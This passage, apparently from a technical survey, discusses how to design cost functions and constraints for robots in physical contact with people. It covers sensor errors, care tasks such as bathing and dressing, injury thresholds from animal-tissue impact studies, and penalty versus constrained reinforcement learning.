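Sensor errors don't change the contacts that a fixed program makes, but a learner changes its contacts to lower the recorded cost, so it tends towards those that the sensor under-reads. For example, if the gripper and the upper arm each push with 150 newtons, but the upper arm's pad reads 90, only the gripper's push adds to the cost. Training then favours the push with the upper arm, although it pushes the person just as hard.

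This can happen even if the sensor is right on average. Suppose a robot can do a task using any of ten contacts. Each exerts 150 newtons and has a fixed reading error drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 newtons. The lowest of the ten readings will be about 135 newtons on average. A policy that settles on that contact appears to stay under the 140-newton limit but exceeds it every time. More practice doesn't help, because the error is the same each time.

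The margin therefore has to cover the largest error across the contacts the robot can make, not just the average error. Finding that error requires pressing the robot against a calibrated gauge in many postures and at many points on its body, including awkward ones such as the upper arm of the UR10e.

Training in simulation is a better solution because the simulator computes the contact forces directly. The designer can calculate the cost from the simulator's force and body region, while the policy receives only simulated sensor readings with realistic noise, delay and gaps. The policy then cannot lower its cost just by switching to contacts that the sensor under-reads. If the readings don't show whether the robot is near a hand or a face, the policy has to move the robot in a way that keeps the cost low in both cases.

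*FORGE* (2026) uses simulated contact forces to improve a force estimator. A network learns the difference between a momentum observer's estimate and the simulated force, then predicts this correction on the real humanoid robot from data the robot can observe. The method estimates only slowly changing forces, so it would miss the peak of an impact. Any error in the simulator's contact model also affects its estimates, as it would affect a cost computed from simulated forces.

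Once deployed, the robot can only estimate contact force and body region. It can still combine sources cautiously. The robot hand in *Steerable and Reactive Grasping* registers contact when either the momentum observer or a touch sensor detects it, which reduces missed contacts but increases false alarms. If the robot continues to learn during deployment, the cost also has to be computed from estimates and should use the upper bound $\tilde u$. The designer also has to repeat the gauge measurements after retraining, because the new policy may make contacts that the first calibration did not cover.

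## Separating intended from harmful contact in care tasks

Cost functions for bathing, dressing, feeding and lifting need to separate the contact a task requires from contact that may harm. A robot has to press on a forearm to wash it, so penalizing all contact would teach it not to wash. Penalizing only force above the industrial limits would permit too much. The standard allows 160 newtons of sustained force on the lower arm, so a robot could scrub an elderly person's forearm with 150 newtons for ten minutes without penalty.

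The size of a contact force is not enough to distinguish intended from harmful contact. In the bathing simulation of He and colleagues, each control method made 140 attempts to touch, scrub or push the forearm, upper arm or abdomen. VoxPoser, a planner that uses language and vision models to map where the gripper should go, had a median peak force of 1.5 newtons. It reached the forearm in 57 of 60 attempts but completed the task in 20, often because it moved too weakly to scrub or push. π0.5, a general-purpose robot model with no training in care tasks, touched the person in 30 attempts, always on the wrong body region. Its median peak force was 15.4 newtons, below the study's limits of 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen. At least half of these unwanted contacts would therefore have passed a check on force alone.

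### Ways to draw the line

The simplest method is to infer the intended contact from the instruction. "Gently scrub the right forearm" names a body region and implies a tool, here a cloth, so the designer can permit contact between those two and treat all other contact as unwanted. The cloth may press on the forearm but not on the face, and the robot's elbow may not press on anything.

Some tasks need more than one permitted pair. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) recorded people washing others and found that when the person washing used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand supporting the body, not the one wiping. A two-armed bathing robot would need a higher limit for its supporting hand, but only on the regions where a carer would hold someone.

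The phase of the task matters too. A force of 6 newtons is useful during wiping, but during the approach it means the robot has misjudged the distance. Zhang et al. describe safety as a force envelope over time that bounds the force, its rate of change and its impulse, with separate limits for each region and phase. He et al. suggest that once contact begins, the robot should aim for measurable progress, such as the distance the cloth has slid, because VoxPoser remained cautious after contact and touched people without washing them.

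Forces of the same size can be intended or harmful depending on their direction. When a robot washes someone, pressing the cloth into the skin cleans it, but friction also drags the skin sideways. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, pressing with 6 newtons produces 3 newtons of drag. In dressing, a pull along the arm moves the sleeve, but a growing pull across the arm suggests that the garment has caught on the elbow.

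The person receiving care can also tell the robot which contact is unwanted. In *PrioriTouch*, a bathing system by Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), when a person says something like "my stomach hurts a bit", software identifies the body region and slightly lowers its force limit. In a separate test, ten of eleven participants preferred describing how they felt to specifying a force in newtons. Speech is too slow to soften an impact, but it can correct prolonged contact. People who cannot speak could use a wearable wince detector designed to stop assistive robots, such as the one cited in *Assistive Gym* by Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019).

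A learned classifier could estimate whether a touch is wanted from its force pattern and location. Pagliarani and colleagues note that learned tactile features can help distinguish intended interaction from a collision. This is difficult because unwanted contacts are rare. Suppose 20 of 2,000 contacts are unwanted and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time. It catches 19 of the 20, but it also flags 99 wanted contacts. Its training labels may also be wrong, because a person who feels little or cannot protest will seem to accept every touch. It is therefore safer to let the classifier lower the permitted force but never raise it.

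### Preference costs in Assistive Gym

Assistive Gym, the set of simulated care tasks mentioned earlier, combines several of these distinctions. Its reward subtracts seven weighted costs, which the designer switches on or off for each task.

| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| High gripper speed | 0.25 |
| Force away from the place that needs assistance | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 N near that place | 0.05 |
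| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| Force from a garment on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

A spoon can therefore press lightly at the mouth without adding to the cost, while the same force on the cheek does add to it. But if the force costs are calculated in newtons, as the 10-newton threshold suggests, pushing with 100 newtons in the wrong place adds no more to the cost than one unit of spilled food. The threshold is also the same for every body region.

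Erickson and colleagues trained four robots on six tasks. When the person kept still, the best robot succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts at feeding, 26 per cent at dressing, 24 per cent at bathing and 8 per cent at lifting an arm onto a bed. The lifting policies often used the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the arm and incurred a large penalty. Lifting needs a large force over a broad area, so a low force limit would prevent the task, while a pressure limit would prevent only lifting with the thin edge.

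When the simulated person also learned to help, success rose to 81 per cent in bathing and 89 per cent in dressing. That person was strong enough to lift an arm against gravity, so the lower success rates without this help are more relevant for someone who cannot.

### Force limits in dressing

Two studies with real people used much lower limits than the industrial ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, trained a robot in simulation to pull a sleeve over an arm using camera data. Their simulator could not reproduce the forces of stretched cloth accurately, so they trained a separate network on 264 real dressing trials with eleven people. This network predicts the next force from the camera data, the last five force readings and a proposed action. At each step the robot solves

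$$\max_a\;\pi(a\mid o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat f(o,F,a)\le 5.4\ \text{N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $o$ the camera data, $F$ the recent forces and $\hat f$ the predicted force. In practice, the program samples actions, discards those whose predicted force is too high, and carries out the remaining action that is most likely under $\pi$. If none remains, which happened in 4 per cent of steps, it takes the action with the lowest predicted force.

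In 240 trials with ten other people, the sleeve covered 81 per cent of the arm on average, compared with 71 per cent for two versions without the force limit. The average excess over 5.4 newtons was 0.09 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the other two versions. High force usually meant that the garment had snagged, so avoiding it also helped the robot to finish. But the small average does not rule out hard pulls. Trials stopped only above 15 newtons, and the average would be the same if the force came close to that level in about one step in a hundred and stayed within 5.4 newtons in the rest.

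The participants in that study held their arms still. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, let people wave, scratch their heads or use a phone while the robot dressed them. They argue that filtering by predicted force works less well here because the robot does not know where the arm will go. In their simulation, the filter covered 37 per cent of the upper arm and their own method 64 per cent. They retrained the policy on 192 real trials, adding a force penalty to the reward:

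$$r=r_{\text{progress}}-0.1\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{8}\right)^2$$

The penalty is 0.025 at 4 newtons and 0.1 at 8 newtons. It stays at 0.1 for higher forces, so 17 newtons gets the same penalty as 8. The only further distinction by force is the stop at 18 newtons.

Twelve people took part in 264 trials, 168 of them with the new method, which covered 85 per cent of the arm on average. Coverage fell to 60 per cent when people lowered their arms, partly because the garment hid the arm from the camera. Hao and colleagues compared the methods in the human study by dressed length and participants' ratings, so the results do not show whether the penalty reduced the forces on people. Both dressing studies measured force at the gripper, but a sleeve caught on the elbow may concentrate that force on a small patch of skin.

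### Why the industrial limits do not transfer

The industrial pressure limits are based on pain in healthy adults. Older people's skin can be thin enough to tear under a sideways pull that would not hurt a factory worker, and the tables contain no limit for sideways force. Someone with nerve damage or a spinal injury may feel no pain, so they may not object or pull away when the pressure reaches a pain-based limit.

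Many care recipients cannot pull away. A weak arm on a mattress behaves more like a clamped body part than a free one, so the higher limits for transient contact are not justified. The lower limits for sustained contact are also inadequate, because they do not decrease further after half a second, while a wash lasts for minutes and prolonged loading can damage tissue without causing pain.

The care studies have the same gap. The participants in the two dressing evaluations were between 19 and 39 years old, and the eight people in the bathing trial of Madan and colleagues had no visible mobility limitations. Sun and colleagues expect their force model to work for older people if they train it on data from that age group. Such training might make the model's predictions accurate, but it would not show that 5.4 newtons is safe for older skin.

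Pagliarani and colleagues give a premature baby as an extreme case, where contact near the head or airway requires evidence specific to the baby's vulnerability. They want every safety claim to name the intended users, the task and the permitted kinds of contact.

A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. The 2014 edition deals with mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person's movement, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, which may include some bathing or lifting robots. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards, including harmful contact, to reduce the risks by design, and to make safety functions such as force control sufficiently reliable. It has no table of force and pressure limits for each body region, so the manufacturer must find and justify suitable limits for the cost function.

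### A cost for wiping a forearm

Suppose a robot has to wipe the right forearm with a flat, cloth-covered pad. The designer chooses a wanted band of 3 to 8 newtons and a ceiling of 15. These values are illustrative. The band lies above the 1.5 newtons that often proved too weak in simulation, and the ceiling is less than half the 35 newtons that He and colleagues allowed. The reward and costs at each step are

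$$r=w\,\Delta A\;\mathbf 1[\,3\le f\le 8\,],\qquad c_{\text{pad}}=\left(\frac{\max(0,\,f-8)}{15-8}\right)^2,\qquad c_{\text{else}}=\sum_j\frac{f_j}{5}$$

Here $f$ is the force with which the flat of the pad presses on the forearm, $\Delta A$ is the area of skin wiped for the first time, and $w$ is a weight. The bracket equals 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. The forces $f_j$ come from all other contacts, including those made by the pad's edge.

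| Contact | Earns reward | Pad cost | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad slides over the forearm at 2 N | no | 0 | 0 |
| Pad slides over the forearm at 6 N | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Pad slides over the forearm at 12 N | no | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pad reaches 15 N and the robot releases the arm | no | 1.00 | 0 |
| Edge of the pad presses on the forearm at 6 N | no | 0 | 1.2 |
| Pad slides over the abdomen at 6 N | no | 0 | 1.2 |
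| Pad wipes correctly at 6 N while the robot's elbow presses on the chest at 10 N | yes | 0 | 2.0 |

Under the industrial force limits, all seven contacts would have zero cost. The two costs again need separate budgets. The reward depends on newly wiped skin, so the robot gains nothing by pressing in one place. But resting the pad on the arm still has zero cost, so the designer should add a time limit for each patch of skin and, for fragile skin, a limit on sideways force.

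Han and Kim's error of 2.6 newtons for a single contact is about half the width of this band, so the robot needs a force sensor near the pad. The person will also move. In the 2026 recordings of bathing, patients moved substantially, both voluntarily and in response to the washing. The industrial standard gives the lower arm a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, so an arm that rose by one millimetre against a rigidly held pad could add up to 40 newtons. If the pad's mounting had a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, a rise of five millimetres would add only about 2.5 newtons.

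*SkinGrip* (Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2024) tested a soft bathing manipulator in 96 trials with twelve participants. The manipulator cleaned 88.8 per cent of the target area on arms and 81.4 per cent on legs, far more than a rigid tool did.

### Who sets the limits, and how a person withdraws

Researchers have mostly set these limits themselves. Sun and colleagues chose 5.4 newtons based on the forces in successful trials and thought it would be comfortable. The later dressing penalty uses 8 newtons, the 95th percentile of the forces the robot applied during data collection, which is not a measure of what the person can tolerate. He and colleagues present their threshold of 35 per cent of a pain limit as a cautious example, not a calibrated value.

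Madan and colleagues asked 98 people, many with disabilities or limited mobility, where they would accept a robot's touch. They then set the limit for each body region $b$ as

$$f_{\max}(b)=0.7\,f_{\text{pain}}(b)\,S(b)$$

$S$ is how often participants accepted touch on that region, divided by the figure for the most accepted region. With the pain limits that He and colleagues use, the formula allows up to 70 newtons on the forearm, and 21 on the abdomen if people accept touch there half as often. Using the survey takes likely users' views into account, but scaling pain limits by $S$ conflates willingness to be touched with physical tolerance. If people accept touch on the abdomen only a tenth as often, the formula still permits 4.2 newtons there, even for someone who has refused any touch.

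Consent works better as a separate condition:

$$f_{\max}(b)=g(b)\,\min\{f_{\text{care}}(b),\,f_{\text{person}}(b)\}$$

Here $g$ is 1 while the person agrees to contact on that region and 0 otherwise. A nurse or therapist who knows the condition of the person's skin and how well they feel touch sets $f_{\text{care}}$, and the person sets $f_{\text{person}}$. If $f_{\text{care}}$ is 15 newtons, the limit is 10 when the person asks for at most 10, and 15 when the person asks for 20. The default for $g$ should be 0, particularly for regions such as the genitals and buttocks, which the survey participants rarely selected. Silence should not change $g$ to 1, since a person may be unable to feel the contact or to object.

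When the robot's arm touches several regions of the body, responding to a request for less force on the abdomen may increase the force on the shoulder. Madan and colleagues rank the regions, and their controller reduces the force on a lower-ranked region only in ways that do not disturb a higher-ranked one. After a complaint, the robot retracts, tries new rankings in a simulation of the scene and then resumes. Seven of the eight participants in the bathing trial preferred this approach to a simpler method that reordered the regions whenever a force exceeded its limit.

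People may also want to stop for reasons that force sensors don't detect. Participants rated *RABBIT* (2024), a bed-bathing robot with preset speed and force, 4.83 out of 5 for comfort, but one said the greatest discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm. The robot should accept a request to stop even when it has measured no breach of a force or pressure limit, and the request should take effect outside the cost function so that no task reward can outweigh it.

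Both dressing studies ended a trial when the participant asked, but switching off the motors does not always end contact safely. A robot that freezes with a sleeve halfway up an arm traps the person, and one that lets go while lifting an arm drops the arm. The designer has to specify how the robot releases the person in each phase, such as by easing the sleeve back or lowering the arm onto the bed, and keep the force limits active until the release is complete.

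## Covering injuries that peak force and pressure miss

Cost functions based on the contact limits prevent injury only if a contact too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure. Park and colleagues designed their pain experiment on that assumption, and Zanella and colleagues use it to justify pain limits as a cautious criterion. However, some contacts injure before they hurt. A cost function based on force and pressure can also miss injuries that depend on other factors, such as how far a joint bends or how often the robot rubs the same skin.

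### Pain as a stand-in for injury

For single blunt impacts, the assumption holds fairly well. Han and colleagues photographed the skin of their 37 volunteers immediately after the impact that first caused pain. They found no bruises and two cases of redness, both on thighs struck by the narrow wedge. However, bruises can take hours to appear, so the photographs may have missed some.

*A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* (2023) reports a test in which researchers struck 22 volunteers with a pendulum at four places on the hand and arm, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then compared existing pain limits with the load at which a quarter of people would be injured. The pain limits were below this load at some of the four places but not all. Where a limit was above it, more than a quarter of people could bruise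 at a load the limit allows.

These experiments used blunt objects on healthy volunteers. Repeating them with sharp objects such as screw tips would be unethical, so the evidence for those comes from tests on dead animals.

### Sharp objects and clamped hands

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) used pig dew claws, the small rear toes of a pig's foot, as stand-ins for human fingers. They dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto the claws at 0.2 to 2.0 metres per second. Each weight ended in one of three aluminium shapes: a right-angled wedge, a pointed corner (which the paper calls an edge) or a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick. They made 351 impacts on claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks, then opened the tissue to check for muscle and bone damage. The table gives average peak forces in newtons, with standard deviations.

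| Shape | Pig, imprint only | Pig, skin cut | Chicken, skin cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 498 ± 389 | 1,279 ± 772 | 93 ± 27 |
| Corner | 197 ± 192 | 496 ± 391 | 78 ± 18 |
| Sheet | 350 ± 351 | 860 ± 448 | 94 |

The standard allows a transient force of 280 newtons on the hand, about three times the force that cut chicken skin. The pig averages are higher, but the measurements vary so widely that the corner probably cut some claws below 280 newtons too. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 for chicken and 1 to 6 for pig. Slaughterhouses also treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it. The force needed to cut a human hand may therefore be well below the pig values.

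*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, which presents the SARA shield safety filter, concludes from this study that the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage. This is true of the force and energy limits, which were meant only for blunt shapes. The pressure limit would still rule out these contacts if the designer assigned the tip a realistic area.

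Kirschner and colleagues also had a robot drive a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and an electronics board at 0.2 metres per second into claws held against a wall. The screwdriver struck bone 16 times and the board 13 times, leaving imprints but no open wounds. With 95 per cent confidence, 16 contacts without an open wound rule out only open-wound rates above 17 per cent.

The paper suggests that speeds below 0.5 metres per second can avoid open injuries. A follow-up by the same group describes the results less favourably, reporting that speeds of 0.25 metres per second and above easily cut the skin. A designer should start from the lower speed.

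### Free hands and glancing blows

Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*. They hung the pig tissue on a pendulum that could swing away, and struck it with a second pendulum that represented a robot with an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kilograms. The tissue pendulum had an effective mass of either 2.6 kilograms, to represent a hand and lower arm, or 6.4 kilograms, to represent a whole arm. The table shows the percentage of the 720 impacts that cut the skin, with the lighter arm first.

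| Shape | Up to 2.0 m/s | Up to 1.0 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 20 / 32 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Corner | 54 / 63 | 25 / 32 | 0 / 17 |
| Sheet | 41 / 40 | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 |

The low probabilities of injury that the abstract reports below 0.5 metres per second hold for the wedge and sheet, but the corner cut the skin in one of six impacts with the heavier arm. The back of the pig's foot withstood the wedge and sheet better than the claws did. The standard sets the same force limit for the hand and the fingers, but the researchers estimate that, if imprints are acceptable, a robot that can tell a hand from a finger could move up to eight times faster when only the hand is at risk.

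Most accidental contacts are not perpendicular. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, therefore made 1,080 impacts at angles of 45 and 70 degrees, where 90 would be head-on. They used the same three shapes at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and graded the injuries:

- S0: no visible injury, or marks that fade
- S1: a minor injury that needs first aid, such as a cut or graze
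- S2: a reversible injury that needs medical treatment, such as a damaged tendon or a fracture
- S3: an irreversible injury
- S4: a fatal injury

Injuries of grade S1 or S2 occurred in 19 per cent of impacts at 70 degrees and 11 per cent at 45. Cuts fell from 80 at 70 degrees to 27 at 45, but grazes rose from 19 to 31. The researchers conclude that head-on contact is the worse case for a free hand. Thresholds based on head-on contact are therefore cautious for cuts, but not necessarily for grazes.

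The next table gives energies, in joules, below which the experiments suggest little risk of open skin injury. The first two columns list the values SARA shield uses from the 2024 experiments, and the last column comes from the 2026 study with the heavier arm.

| Shape | Clamped | Free, head-on | Free, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.68 |
| Corner | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.78 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 1.10 |

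A cost for sharp contact could compare the robot's kinetic energy with these values:

$$c_{\text{sharp}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\tfrac12 m_R v^2}{K_{\lim}(\text{shape, clamped or free})}-1\right)$$

The filter in the palm handover allows 0.30 joules. If the gripper holds a screw with its tip exposed, this energy is just under the corner's value for a free hand but 15 times the value for a clamped hand. With the assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms, using the clamped value would reduce the permitted speed from 0.8 to about 0.2 metres per second.

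These thresholds are less certain than they look. The gentlest impact with the corner in the 2026 study had about 0.72 joules, and a few impacts at the lowest settings cut the skin. The threshold of 0.78 joules therefore mostly reflects the lowest energies tested, and Kirschner and colleagues call for gentler tests with this shape. They define a threshold as the 5th percentile of the energies at which injuries occurred, which differs from the energy at which 5 per cent of contacts cause injury. Their threshold for injuries needing medical treatment is 3.78 joules at 70 degrees, but one impact at 45 degrees damaged a tendon at 2.87 joules.

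Combining the animal data with the standard creates another problem. SARA shield allows a wedge to hit a free hand with 2.0 joules but a blunt surface with only 0.49, because the wedge's limit is based on cuts and the blunt limit on pain. A learner trained on this table could move twice as fast by turning the wedge towards the person. The blunt limit should therefore apply to every shape unless the sharp limit is lower.

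### Head acceleration and rate of loading

A blow can injure the brain by accelerating the head, even if it does little damage at the point of contact. Car-crash engineers use the head injury criterion, calculated from the head's acceleration $a$ in multiples of gravity:

$$\text{HIC}=\max_{t_1,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

United States crash rules limit the head injury criterion to 700 for an average adult male dummy, measured over at most 15 milliseconds. This threshold is well established, but it concerns severe injury. Suppose a Panda arm with the standard's effective mass moves at 2 metres per second and hits a face that is free to move. The two-mass formula predicts a force of about 860 newtons, 13 times the limit for the face, but the head injury criterion is only about 13. A cost function based on that criterion would therefore allow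 blows far above the force limit. If the head is clamped, it hardly accelerates, so the criterion stays near zero even while the robot crushes the head.

The criterion also ignores rotation of the head, which can cause concussion. Zanella and colleagues mention head impact power, a measure that relates the rate of energy transfer to the probability of concussion. Either measure could flag severe impacts in simulation, but at the speeds used in collaborative applications, penalizing any head contact, as suggested earlier, protects people better.

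The rate of loading also matters for soft organs, which fast compression can damage even when the same compression applied slowly would not. For the chest, crash engineers use the viscous criterion, which multiplies the speed of compression by the compression as a share of chest depth. European crash rules limit it to 1.0 metre per second. If a Panda arm hits the chest with exactly 280 newtons, the transient limit, the two-mass model gives a value of about 0.02 metres per second. The chest therefore needs no separate cost for the rate of loading while the force limit holds. There is no comparable criterion for the hand.

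### Rubbing, repetition and long pressing

Grazing depends on how hard and how far a surface drags across the skin. A natural quantity is the friction work per unit of skin area:

$$w=\frac1A\sum_t f_{\text{drag},t}\,\Delta s_t$$

Here $f_{\text{drag}}$ is the sideways force, $\Delta s$ is the distance the surface slides during a step, and $A$ is the area it rubs. If a pad drags with 3 newtons over 20 centimetres, each stroke does 0.6 joules of work. A hundred strokes do 60 joules, but the peak force and pressure stay the same. The 2026 experiments cover a single stroke by bare metal, so they don't support a limit for repeated rubbing with cloth or rubber.

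Repeated taps on one spot pose a similar problem. A cost could add up a dose, as engineers do for metal fatigue:

$$D=\sum_i\left(\frac{F_i}{F_{\lim}}\right)^n$$

For 100 taps at half the limit, the dose is 25 if $n$ is 2 and about 6 if $n$ is 4. The robot would therefore have to stop after about a quarter as many taps if $n$ is 2, and the pain studies give no basis for choosing $n$. A cap on the number of contacts per shift is just as arbitrary but easier to explain to the worker.

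Prolonged pressure can cut off the blood supply without hurting much at first. According to an old rule in nursing, the smallest blood vessels close at about 0.4 N/cm². The standard's lowest limit for the hand is nearly 500 times as high. Even the nursing figure is not a safe limit for everyone, because the pressure people tolerate depends on how long it lasts, the tissue beneath and the person's health. The time limit per patch of skin suggested for wiping a forearm is therefore easier to defend than a pressure limit alone.

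### Joints, eyes and throat

A robot can sprain a finger with a modest force. A push of 50 newtons on a fingertip, 8 centimetres from the knuckle, bends the knuckle with 4 newton metres. Spread over one square centimetre, that push reaches only 36 per cent of the hand's sustained force limit and 26 per cent of its lowest pressure limit, so the contact cost is zero even if the finger is bending backwards. The cost needs the joint's angle $\theta$:

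$$c_{\text{joint}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\theta-\theta_{\text{safe}}}{\theta_{\text{end}}-\theta_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2$$

A simulator with a jointed human body can supply this angle. The end of the range, $\theta_{\text{end}}$, can be measured on the person, which makes it a defensible limit for slow movements. A torque limit is harder to justify. *Injury risk of interphalangeal and metacarpophalangeal joints under impact loading* reports impact tests on 21 cadaver hands and describes injuries to these finger joints as particularly disabling. But the tests used blunt blows, which provide little evidence about slow twisting.

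None of the standard's 29 points lies on the eye or the front of the throat, and applying the face limit of 65 newtons to an eye cannot be justified. Published risk curves for eyeball rupture are based mostly on small, fast projectiles, but a screw tip can scratch the eye with far less energy. The best cost function here uses distance, treating any approach within a few centimetres as a breach and allowing no contact force. Tasks such as feeding or shaving require the robot to come close, so they need a physical safeguard, such as a soft tool that bends before it can injure.

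### Falls, heat and powered tools

A sustained push that is harmless to the skin can knock someone over. Suppose a person weighing 75 kilograms stands upright, with the body's centre of mass 10 centimetres in front of the heels, and a robot pushes backwards on the chest at a height of 1.3 metres. The person can resist about

$$F=\frac{75\times9.81\times0.10}{1.3}\approx 57\ \text{N}$$

without leaning or stepping. The standard allows 140. A cost can compare the horizontal push with this balance limit, which follows from mechanics and needs no injury data. It depends on posture, however, and the harm depends on what the person falls against. Brief impacts need a similar check on how fast they set the body moving. Zanella and colleagues point out that energy the tissue does not absorb can cause such secondary motion.

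Heat has the most firmly established threshold. ISO 13732-1, a standard on touching hot surfaces, gives burn thresholds by material and contact time, roughly 65 °C for one second on bare metal and 51 °C for one minute. A cost function can use these directly if the robot measures the temperature of its tool and workpiece. The sharp-contact thresholds do not cover a spinning drill or an active blade, because the tool's motor can keep supplying energy after the arm has stopped. Any contact with a powered tool should count as a breach, and a safety function should switch the tool off when a person comes near.

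### Energy or force and pressure

Several of these terms use energy, and some researchers would prefer to base all contact limits on it. A controller can calculate kinetic energy from mass and speed before contact, while peak force also depends on the stiffness of the tissue. Zanella and colleagues add that the energy needed to fracture a skull varied less with loading rate than peak force did, and that injury thresholds vary less between people than pain does. In the 2026 experiments, the measured forces had no interpretable relationship to injury, perhaps because the contacts were so short, but injuries grew more severe as energy increased.

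But energy predicts injury only when the shape of the contacting object is known. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different effects. Kirschner and colleagues warn that their thresholds apply only to comparable contact surfaces.

The database also records the robot's kinetic energy, not the energy transferred in the contact. A 1.43-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres per second and a 9.33-kilogram robot moving at 0.78 metres per second both carry about 2.9 joules. According to the two-mass formula, the light robot transfers 1.8 joules to a free 2.6-kilogram arm, and the heavy robot transfers 0.6 joules. A single threshold on kinetic energy must therefore be too strict for the heavy robot or too lax for the light one.

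Energy probably doesn't capture the cumulative load of a steady press, although Zanella and colleagues also suggest that it does so for sustained contact. Pushing on a clamped hand with 100 newtons does about 0.07 joules of work while the tissue compresses and no more after that, whether the push lasts a second or ten minutes.

Energy is a suitable measure for sharp objects and for decisions made before impact, provided the designer knows the object's shape and whether the hand can recoil. Force and pressure remain better for blunt contact, where the evidence comes from living people, and are necessary when the robot presses on a person. Neither approach is supported by good data on mild injuries from everyday tools.

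### How many terms to add

Each added term covers another injury but also introduces a number that someone has to justify. If ten terms each wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless handovers, and their errors are independent, the cost function penalises about 18 per cent of harmless handovers. The learner may then avoid the task, or the designer may loosen the budget so far that it also permits real breaches.

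New terms can also conflict with the task and with each other. A limit on rubbing makes washing harder, and a limit on joint angle makes dressing harder. A robot that shifts its grip to lower the pressure on one patch of skin may bend the person's finger further.

A strict constraint is easiest to justify where the threshold is well supported, as it is for heat, or where the task requires no contact, as with the eyes. Less well-supported values, such as the fatigue exponent or the pig-skin energies, are more useful for flagging simulated contacts that an engineer should inspect. Often the designer can remove the hazard instead. For example, if the gripper encloses the tip of the screw until the handover is finished, there is no need to estimate how much energy it takes for the tip to cut a hand.

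## Training the policy: penalty, constraint or safety filter

After settling the cost terms, a designer still has to choose a penalty, a constraint or a safety filter, or combine them. The palm handover allows a comparison because Mulkana and colleagues trained with a penalty, tested two constrained learners on the same task, and added a filter before the robot interacted with people.

### A fixed price on force

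Their reward at each step is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$r=w_r\,r_{\text{reach}}+w_s\,r_{\text{force}}+w_j\,r_{\text{smooth}}+w_p\,r_{\text{approach}}$$

The reach term is minus the distance to the hand, or 500 once the gripper reaches the object. The force term is 50 minus the contact force $F$ in newtons. The smoothness term compares successive steps, and the approach term favours large steps far from the hand. The printed formula adds the smoothness term, which would reward jerky movement. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since the text describes a penalty and the trained robot moved more smoothly than its competitors.

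With the final force weight of 2, a grasp with a force of $F$ newtons earns $500+2(50-F)=600-2F$ points. Each additional newton lowers the reward by two points, both above and below the 50-newton limit. The total stays positive below 300 newtons, while a gripper that never reaches the hand collects only small negative rewards. Even if every grasp the robot could find pressed with 200 newtons, it would earn more by grasping than by not grasping.

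The learner also trades force against time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives ten steps later is worth about 10 per cent less. Ignoring the smaller terms, a grasp at 38 newtons is worth as much as one at 10 newtons that comes ten steps later.

The researchers trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm that also rewards varied actions. They compared five sets of weights over 1,000 simulated episodes.

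| Reach | Force | Smoothness | Approach | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over 50 N in 52% of episodes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over 50 N in 13%, with no loss of speed |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Overly cautious movement |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Steadier speed, but still an abrupt approach |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Over 50 N in 0.2%, with the fastest safe completion |

Mulkana and colleagues attribute the caution in the third row to the force weight of 2. The last row has the same weight, but the behaviour changed once the reward also covered how the gripper moves. A designer who changes any part of the task reward therefore has to tune the force penalty again.

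### A price that follows the cost

With a constraint, the designer sets the cost budget $d$ and the algorithm searches for the price. The usual method is Lagrangian training, which alternates two updates:

$$\pi\leftarrow\text{improve }\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big\}$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected total reward and cost, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. It rises while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

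The robot breaches the limit during training because the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to grow before it changes the robot's behavior. Suppose a hurried grasp earns 10 points more than a gentle one but presses at 1.5 times the contact limit, an excess of 0.5. The gentle grasp becomes the better choice only once $\lambda$ passes 20. If the budget is 0.01, the step size is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at zero, it rises by 0.049 per update and passes 20 after 409 updates. With 100 handovers per update, the robot will have made about 41,000 hard grasps by then.

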